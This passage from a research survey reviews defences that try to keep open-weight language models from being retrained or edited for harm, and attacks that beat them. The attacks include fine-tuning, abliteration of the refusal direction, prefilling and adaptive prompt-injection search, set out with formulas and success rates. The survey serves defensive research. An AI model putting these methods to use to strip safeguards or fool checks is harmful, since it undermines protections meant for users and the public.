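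This protection depends on the attacker following a similar path, and the attacker can choose a different one. Suppose z measures how far one weight is from the value the attacker wants, and the attacker's loss is ½cz², where c sets how steeply the loss curves. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies z by 1 − ηc. Starting from z = 1:

| Model | Curvature c | Learning rate η | Multiplier per step | Outcome |
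|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | z falls to about 0.001 in 64 steps |
| Defended | 30 | 0.1 | −2 | z doubles in size at every step |
| Defended | 30 | 0.01 | 0.7 | z falls below 0.001 in 20 steps |

A developer who simulated only attacks with η = 0.1 would conclude that the steeper loss gave perfect protection. Simulating 64,000 steps would lead to the same conclusion, because the mistake is testing only one learning rate. An attacker who sets η to 1/c reaches the target in one step on either model, so the defence has only changed which learning rate works.

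In real attacks, the loss curves differently in different directions and AdamW rescales each step, so this shows only how a defence can depend on the attacker's step size. But it fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the most reliable attack began with small steps, whereas all of TAR's simulated attackers took full-sized steps from the start.

Longer or more varied simulated attacks should help, but the developer has to run them many times during training, while an attacker runs a longer attack only once. Adding 64 steps to each simulated attack would add 48,000 steps to TAR's training.

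Training against a specific attack can work well, but developers have to find the attack first. One attack that mixed retain-set and forget-set texts had restored biology accuracy to 58.7% on an earlier version of the model. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of that kind to training, the 500-step attack restored accuracy to only 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

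A model can also satisfy TAR's objective without losing any knowledge. The objective requires high uncertainty after the simulated attacks, which the model can achieve by hiding the knowledge in a way those attacks don't reverse. The recovery from retain-set texts suggests that this is roughly what happened.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone running an open-weight model can often get what they want without retraining it, by manipulating its prompts or activations with much less effort. TAR's training did not simulate either of these attacks.

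## Retests of defences against retraining

Broader retests have mostly had results similar to those of the TAR retest. In 2026, one group attacked a wide range of defended models with attack settings tuned to each, and another retrained defended models for longer. Most of the defences gave little lasting protection. A third group attacked models without retraining them. It deleted the refusal direction from models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defence meant to ruin a model if someone retrains it for harm, and reported attack success rates from 16% to 96%.

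Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has produced the most durable result so far. This works for specialised knowledge but does not seem to work for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

### Tuning the attack to each model

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Two of the attacks retrained the model on harmless text to see whether this would accidentally weaken its safeguards. Three trained it on harmful answers, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or a French translation of the data. Another three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which also trains on harmful answers but adds a jailbreak to each training prompt. The ninth optimised the numbers that enter the first layer, without changing the weights.

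For each retraining attack, an automatic search tried different learning rates, schedules, prompt formats and training lengths, from 16 to 1,024 steps. The researchers kept the most harmful result among the runs that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They did not tune the ninth attack, which takes seven to eight times as much computing, so its mild results may understate the harm it can do.

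Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Harmfulness here is a StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. A grading model checks whether the answer complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but plain full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker hardly needs jailbreak-tuning. Larger models were also vulnerable in a smaller test, where LoRA training on 64 harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93.

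### How the defences scored

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, with weights released by the defences' developers. The defences were TAR, ReFAT, latent adversarial training, circuit breaking (which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces) and CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. The worst score was 0.88 for the undefended model, 0.87 for CRL and 0.76 for TAR. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the TAR model's score to 24%.

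TAR's measured benefit also depends on the grader. With a second grader, a small model trained for the purpose, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. The attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended one. Some of its resistance is therefore real, though the model has also lost much of its ability.

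Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models, with these results:

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | 0.85 → 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |

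The ranking of these defences is not stable. An earlier version of the abstract by Hossain and colleagues described CRL, under the name Triplet, as often the most robust defence, but the current version omits that finding.

These runs used default settings from the original papers, and many of the defences were designed for a weaker attacker. The researchers therefore tuned Booster and a simplified TAR against a mild attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning helped against this attack, and on Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for every version of both defences. Such a defence might be useful on a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the training and screen the data, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

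### Why longer training wears a defence down

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation in *A Few Steps Further*. They sorted fifteen defences by what each adds to the ordinary training loss L, which keeps a model safe and useful, and found four patterns. In the table, θ stands for the released weights.

| Training objective | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the worst value of L(θ + δ) over small changes δ | Weights or activations close to the original | Vaccine, VAA |
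| L(θ) − β·(loss on harmful text) + α·(usable structure in harmful activations) | The activations as they are at release | Representation noising |
| L(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R penalises a bad outcome | The model after a short attack of a known kind | TAR, Booster |
| L(θ) + a term linking harmful and ordinary training | The link, as measured during the defence | SEAM, SDD |

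In each case, the developer designs the protection using limited assumptions about the attacker. Nothing maintains the protection after release, because the attacker's training loss has no term that keeps the weights inside the protected region. According to this argument, the weights will leave that region after enough training steps.

Zloczower and colleagues offer a classification and a plausible prediction, but they don't prove a theorem or estimate how many steps an attacker needs. Their argument also doesn't rule out that a model could stay stuck because the harmful training signal is too weak to change it.

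To test the prediction, they trained six of the defences, excluding TAR and SEAM, into four models. They then fine-tuned every model with LoRA on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three full passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. Because the data and method stayed the same, a cleverer attack could not explain any loss of resistance.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and the average StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372. The comparison with undefended models is more informative than this count, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

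The attack didn't always lower the model's general performance. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on a set of general questions also rose, from 45.1% to 53.7%.

The one clear exception was VAA, which trains against small weight changes and concentrates on the safety examples a model handles worst. It kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But that model started with a general score of 42.5%, against 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and ended at 37.8% in the run with the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B at the same rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, by which time the general score had dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have little use for that model, so the defence partly worked. Each run used a single random seed, and Zloczower and colleagues point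 out that VAA on Zephyr might fail if the attack continued beyond three passes.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulates attacks of up to 300 steps, nearly five times as many as TAR. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout the attacker's training and combines the results into one score, whereas most earlier tests measured them only at the start and the end.

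### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

A defence can also let the attacker make the model comply, as long as doing so makes the model useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a defence designed to do this.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_h. To a first approximation, this changes the ordinary loss by

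−η(g_h·g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the product g_h·g_b is negative and the ordinary loss goes up. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for this by minimising

−log ℓ(harmful answers) + α·ℓ(refusals) + β·cos(g_h, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second teaches the model to refuse, and the last pushes the gradients in opposite directions. Like TAR, SEAM avoids computing second derivatives. It estimates the gradient of the cosine from ordinary gradients at slightly shifted weights.

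SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked the model by training it on harmful answers for 250 steps. In the test below, the attack used kinds of harm that were not in SEAM's training data.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended / SEAM | General score, undefended / SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% / 11.7% | 51.9% / 49.7% |
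| 0.00005 | 78.5% / 1.5% | 50.2% / 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% / 0.0% | 49.1% / 37.3% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% / 0.0% | 48.9% / 26.6% |

The collapse at high learning rates is expected from the design. However, the gentlest attack narrowly succeeded by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general score is above 30%.

An attacker can try to get round SEAM by mixing ordinary examples into the harmful ones, so that the training also repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues tested this with up to 20% harmful data, and harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. In a later paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture with 10% harmful data. The attack success rate was 73.4% with SEAM and 76.6% without it. They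 used a different model, trained SEAM on a different set of harmful conversations and ran the attack for 20 passes. These are fairly ordinary changes, and any of them could explain why the original protection did not carry over.

### Attacks that need no retraining

Kuo and colleagues mainly asked whether an attacker facing TAR or SEAM needs to fine-tune at all. They abliterated the defended models one layer at a time, using a refusal direction estimated at that layer. The table gives the attack success rate before and after abliteration for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests.

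| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made almost no difference on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what should be the same search. The lowest reported rate, 16%, comes from TAR on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. TAR's advantage was much smaller on Gemma 3 1B, where abliteration succeeded 76% of the time. On the 8B models, prefilling with one fixed opening was far weaker, adding at most nine percentage points to the rate for either defence.

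These rates also reflect a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations of layer and strength on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. With a single combination, chosen in advance on other requests, the rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR, barely above the 5% with no attack. With ten combinations, the rates were 70% and 15%. The full search is a reasonable test, since someone with the weights can easily run 96 variants, but it overstates how often any single edit succeeds against TAR.

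SEAM's formula shows why it leaves this route open. Abliteration changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = −αW r rᵀ

where r is the refusal direction and α the strength. Nobody follows g_h to find this change. It comes from comparing average activations. SEAM controls the angle between g_h and g_b, and that angle does not determine what ΔW will do to ordinary answers. The self-destruction never starts: after abliteration, the SEAM model's MMLU score went from 63.0% to 61.5%.

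TAR has a similar gap. Its training loss covers the weights that its simulated fine-tuning attacks reach, and deleting a direction can produce weights far from all of these. More generally, defences against retraining are designed to make harmful behaviour hard to learn, which does little against an attacker who only has to stop the model refusing.

TAR's partial success is harder to explain. Kuo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests still produced more distinct activations in the abliterated TAR model than in the other two, which may help it keep refusing, but this finding is based on a visual comparison. The TAR model also scored 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% for the undefended one, so it may have failed to give some harmful answers because it was less capable overall.

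### Adding abliteration to the training

Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), uses the new attack as a negative example. ART finds the layer where abliteration makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the weights to make such answers less likely in the abliterated model. A second loss term trains the intact model on refusals. Like TAR, ART takes the gradient at the edited weights and applies it to the original ones. It searches for the worst layer only every ten steps to save compute.

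On Gemma 3 1B, 200 steps of ART nearly halved the success rate of abliteration when there was no other defence. The rate fell from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. The model without another defence also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kuo and colleagues ran both kinds of attack, with these success rates:

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
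|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each defence helped mainly against the kind of edit used in its training. ART did not protect against fine-tuning, and TAR protected much less than ART against abliteration. Combining them gave some protection against both, but two-thirds of abliteration attempts still succeeded.

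The test of ART did not use an attack adapted to that defence. It repeated the same search over layers and strengths on each defended model, which is the same limited kind of tuning that TamperBench does. But the attack deleted only one direction at one layer, and it estimated that direction at the last token of the prompt, which closely matches what ART trains against. The figures for ART are therefore best read as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

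### Removing the knowledge before training

All of these defences start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead trained language models from scratch on data without it. They aimed to keep the models from learning a set of biology facts that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

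They filtered the data in up to two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 papers on the subject. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

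The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. When they fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still showed substantial resistance. They estimate that this resistance is more than ten times what defences added after training had achieved. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

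This durability makes sense if the facts were never in the weights, because the attacker then has to teach them rather than uncover them. Even so, 10,000 steps is not a high barrier, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is the training text, since the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to gather. They leave open how much of this material an attacker would need.

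The weak point of filtering is information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, even though they had not learned the facts in training. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence in the study. This matters less if a search tool can find the information, because a person could then find it without the model, though a model might still help to interpret it.

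O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. It didn't help, and often raised scores on the dangerous material, perhaps because even wrong text on the subject made the models better at guessing answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested the models only on questions with known answers, and none of the models had the training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how much the models could help someone with a practical project.

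Filters also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98% of its target documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removed was harmless. Two newer approaches are meant to discard less text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document, and *DETER* (2026) examines whether the excluded text could be used during pretraining to make a model harder to retrain on the subject later.

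### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as laboratory methods for altering a virus. A model is unlikely to work out these methods from general text, so removing the documents leaves a gap in its knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found a different result for behaviour. Models from an earlier project that had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests do not depend on any particular set of facts. A model that can write a polite letter already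 has most of the skills needed to write a threatening one, and no filter could remove those skills without removing the ability to write.

Many facts also have both good and bad uses, and a filter withholds them from all users. The provider of a closed model could restore them for trusted users through a database that the model consults. This would rely on the model's ability to read supplied text, the same ability that weakens the defence elsewhere. The provider of an open-weight model cannot restrict access this way, because anyone running the model can supply the same text.

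## Training a model to recover when its answer has been started for it

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, and it takes less effort than any of the edits covered so far. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried it on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Every model gave harmful answers, and many models did so for more than 95% of the requests.

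The natural negative example is a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Training on such examples teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and, with one addition, also protects against several attacks that were not in the training data. However, the main experiment did not include attacks designed to defeat the defence. Other researchers designed such attacks against three defences trained on attack examples and broke all three. A newer method, which trains the model's activations, resisted adaptive jailbreaks much better than it resisted instructions hidden in the model's input.

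### Why the first few words matter

The usual explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model with no safety training tends to continue such an opening with a refusal. When they prefilled the base version of Llama 2 7B with a refusal opening, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening.

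Refusal training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers y to requests x and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position k:

D_k = KL(p_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Between the chat and base models, it was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so after those tokens the chat model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. Prefilling supplies the first tokens, so the model skips the positions where it differs most from the base model. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

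The gap comes from the training data. For a request q and a refusal r, ordinary refusal training minimises

−Σ log p(r_i | q, r_<i)

The predictions in this sum all follow the request and the start of a refusal, never the start of a harmful answer. People who write example answers have no reason to begin one harmfully and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply such examples either, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

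The same weakness helps explain why retraining works so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

Their remedy was to add training answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which they report often makes models more robust. (McKenzie and colleagues' written corrections for off-topic answers have the same form.)

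### DeRTa's two objectives

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, proposed a similar remedy at about the same time and added a second training objective. They call the method Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa. Each training case has a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer a. The loss on these cases is

L(θ) = −E[log p(r | q, a_<k)] − E[Σ_t log p("sorry" | q, a_<t)]

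The left-hand term is the negative example described above. It places the first k tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with k drawn at random from zero to the answer's full length. For a question about robbing a bank, the training text might begin with part of a sentence about why planning is essential, then switch to a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal. When k is zero, this is ordinary refusal training.

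The right-hand term trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore gives the model 200 examples of switching to a refusal, compared with one under the left-hand term.

Yuan and colleagues paired 3,000 harmful requests with refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and harmful answers from a Llama 3 8B model that they had fine-tuned to comply. They mixed these with 60,000 clean examples and trained base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral models on the result. For comparison, they trained the same models on 6,000 ordinary refusals.

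They then tried six attacks, none of which appeared in training:

- CodeAttack disguises the request as computer code.
- PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting the request.
- JailbreakChat wraps the request in role-play instructions.
- SelfCipher includes examples of harmful answers in the prompt.
- CompletingAttack removes the formatting that separates the request from the answer, so that the model treats the request as text to complete.
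- AutoDAN searches automatically for a jailbreak prompt, using access to the model's weights.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 70B, as judged by people reading the answers.

| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Harmful openings only | "Sorry" at every position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| JailbreakChat | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
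| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

With both objectives, the average fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. Training on harmful openings alone helped a lot against CompletingAttack but not at all against CodeAttack or PAIR. Training on "sorry" at every position provided most of the protection against attacks through the prompt.

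Showing the model harmful answers does not alone explain the gain. Yuan and colleagues also trained the model on the same refusals and harmful answers with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Attacks still succeeded 60.9% of the time on average, and CodeAttack succeeded 87.5% of the time.

The model trained with DeRTa refuses later in its answers than the model trained on ordinary refusals. About half of its safe answers opened with the refusal, compared with over 80% for the other model. A model that refuses later may already have written something harmful by the time it stops. In the JailbreakChat test, DeRTa blocked 79 of the 82 requests that had got past ordinary training, but in 41 of those cases the model began a harmful answer before breaking off.

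After the training, the model's average score on school maths, general knowledge and everyday instructions fell slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. Those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they are weak evidence about unnecessary refusals.

PAIR and AutoDAN adapt somewhat to the model under attack, because they search for prompts that work on it, but neither exploits the way DeRTa works. The defence depends heavily on one word, "sorry", and someone running an open-weight model can block the model from generating it. None of the six attacks tests that weakness.

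### Resistance to prefilling itself

None of the six attacks writes the start of the model's answer. CompletingAttack comes closest, and harmful openings had a large effect on it, which suggests that they would also help against prefilling. Other experiments measured prefilling directly.

Coalson and Hong's defence spreads refusal over several directions. They tested it by prefilling the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, though they had not trained on such openings. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. They conclude that some models may need training on prefilled answers.

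Brugere and colleagues include training to recover from compliant openings in their defence against deletion of the refusal direction. They wrote 86 such openings in different styles and drew a new one for each harmful request at every training step. Their test attacks used openings held out from training, though of much the same kind.

The order of the training data may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged ordering for DPO and measures how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged DPO suppressed the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and the resulting model also resisted prefilling better.

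A provider can get a similar effect without negative examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of its answer. The activations at those tokens distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than those at the answer's own words. This doesn't protect a model running on an attacker's own machine, because the attacker can leave the tokens out.

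### Whether models notice altered text

A model could also resist prefilling by recognising that it did not write the opening. Three studies from 2026 suggest that current models seldom notice this unless asked, and often fail to notice even when asked.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, because a model might object to harmful content without noticing that someone else had written it. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation.

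When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. Prompts that gave it more help raised detection to 95% for altered reasoning. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, the model recognised it but still went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual choice without recognising it in another 12%. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended more on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference.

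Models detected changes much less often when unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. The models almost never remarked on the change, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models by altering their answers as they wrote them. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Each model was tested on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word, and three other language models judged the results. Depending on the model, the models mentioned that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of answers, but they said that a word had been swapped in fewer than 0.1% of answers overall. Models that commented on the odd word usually called it a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question.

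Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p(x_t | x_<t), which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it then wrote. Average surprisal rose after the swaps in all 19 models. Cetoli takes this as a sign that the models register the interference internally. The rise shows that their predictions changed, but it is not evidence that they recognised tampering, because nonsense makes any text harder to predict.

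Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, studied the working that a model writes before its answer. They used four large open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of change:

- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half
- rewording one step
- rewording everything
- substituting another model's reasoning

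Half of the cases in the detection tests were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. Models scored about 50% without a warning and only slightly better with one, and many of the gains were too small to rule out chance. The models often failed to notice even when half of the reasoning had been deleted. They were also no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had changed and asked which one. The models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted or reworded step less than 10% of the time.

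A defence that depends on the model recognising text it didn't write would therefore be unreliable. DeRTa doesn't rely on that recognition, because it trains the model to react to harmful content whoever wrote it. An attacker would also find that content harder to disguise than the style of an opening, because they want the answer to be harmful.

### Adaptive attacks on trained defences

Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested involved training the model on attack examples, though DeRTa was not among them. Circuit Breakers, which scrambles activations on harmful text, defends against jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

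All three defenses failed. Circuit Breakers let through 100% of attacks on a standard set of harmful requests, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The other nine defences added instructions to the prompt, filtered inputs or used hidden checks. One, RPO, optimises an added instruction against known jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat it 98% of the time. Data Sentinel, which checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key, failed in every case. The table covers the remaining seven, all used to protect Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from prompt injection in simulated office and travel tasks.

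| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Added instructions | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack succeeded only 30% of the time with no defence, so a low success rate is weak evidence that a defence works. The adaptive attack used a language model to propose new wordings, scored each on the defended system, and kept improving the best ones for up to 800 attempts. When it succeeded against these defences, it typically needed 14 to 46 attempts. For Circuit Breakers and StruQ, Nasr and colleagues instead trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked.

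Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker further. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. In 29 scenarios that both the search and participants in a public competition tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

None of these attacks used prefilling. DeRTa's results on attacks absent from training are better evidence than results on attacks used in training, but it has not been tested against a search of this kind.

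### Matching activations before the answer begins

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did train new attackers against their defence. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plain harmful request and the other is a disguised version that gets past the model. ACT minimises

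L(θ) = E Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(attacked prompt)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean prompt)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h₀ comes from the frozen original model. The sum covers every layer but only the final tokens that both prompts share, usually about six. These mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. If the original model would refuse the plain request, matching its activations at these tokens should make the trained model refuse the disguised one too. Another loss term keeps activations on harmless prompts close to their original values.

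Shah and colleagues compared ACT with training the model to reproduce its clean answer, including the reasoning, when given the attacked prompt. For jailbreaks, both methods used about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts per model.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The jailbreak attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, learning from the replies. The injection attacker had eight attempts per case. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

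| Model | Jailbreaks: undefended | Output training | ACT | Injection: undefended | Output training | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 96% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 100% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 91% | 43% | 50% |

ACT did very well against adaptive jailbreaks on three of the five models, but less well against adaptive prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, the adaptive attacker's injections succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 0.7% for fixed injections of the same kind, so a test with only fixed attacks would have made the defence look almost perfect.

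The jailbreak results also depend on how strong the attacker was. It was a seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on 15 requests. It jailbroke nearly every undefended model, but an attacker trained this way has little to learn from when its attacks rarely succeed, so a success rate of zero may be partly due to a weak search. ACT also lowered general ability. In the jailbreak tests, MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and for every model the drop was larger than with output training.

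Shah and colleagues tested prefilling separately. For each jailbreak that had worked on an undefended model, they copied that model's compliant reasoning into its defended version and let it write the answer. With ACT, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most models with output training complied. On Qwen3-8B, they also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the ACT model refused all 82 requests.

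The position of the training signal may explain this result. A language model processes text from left to right, so the answer cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. If ACT stores the decision to refuse at those tokens, the model can still use it after a harmful opening. However, this was a held-out test of prefilling rather than an adaptive one, because the inserted text came from the undefended model and nobody had tuned it to defeat ACT.

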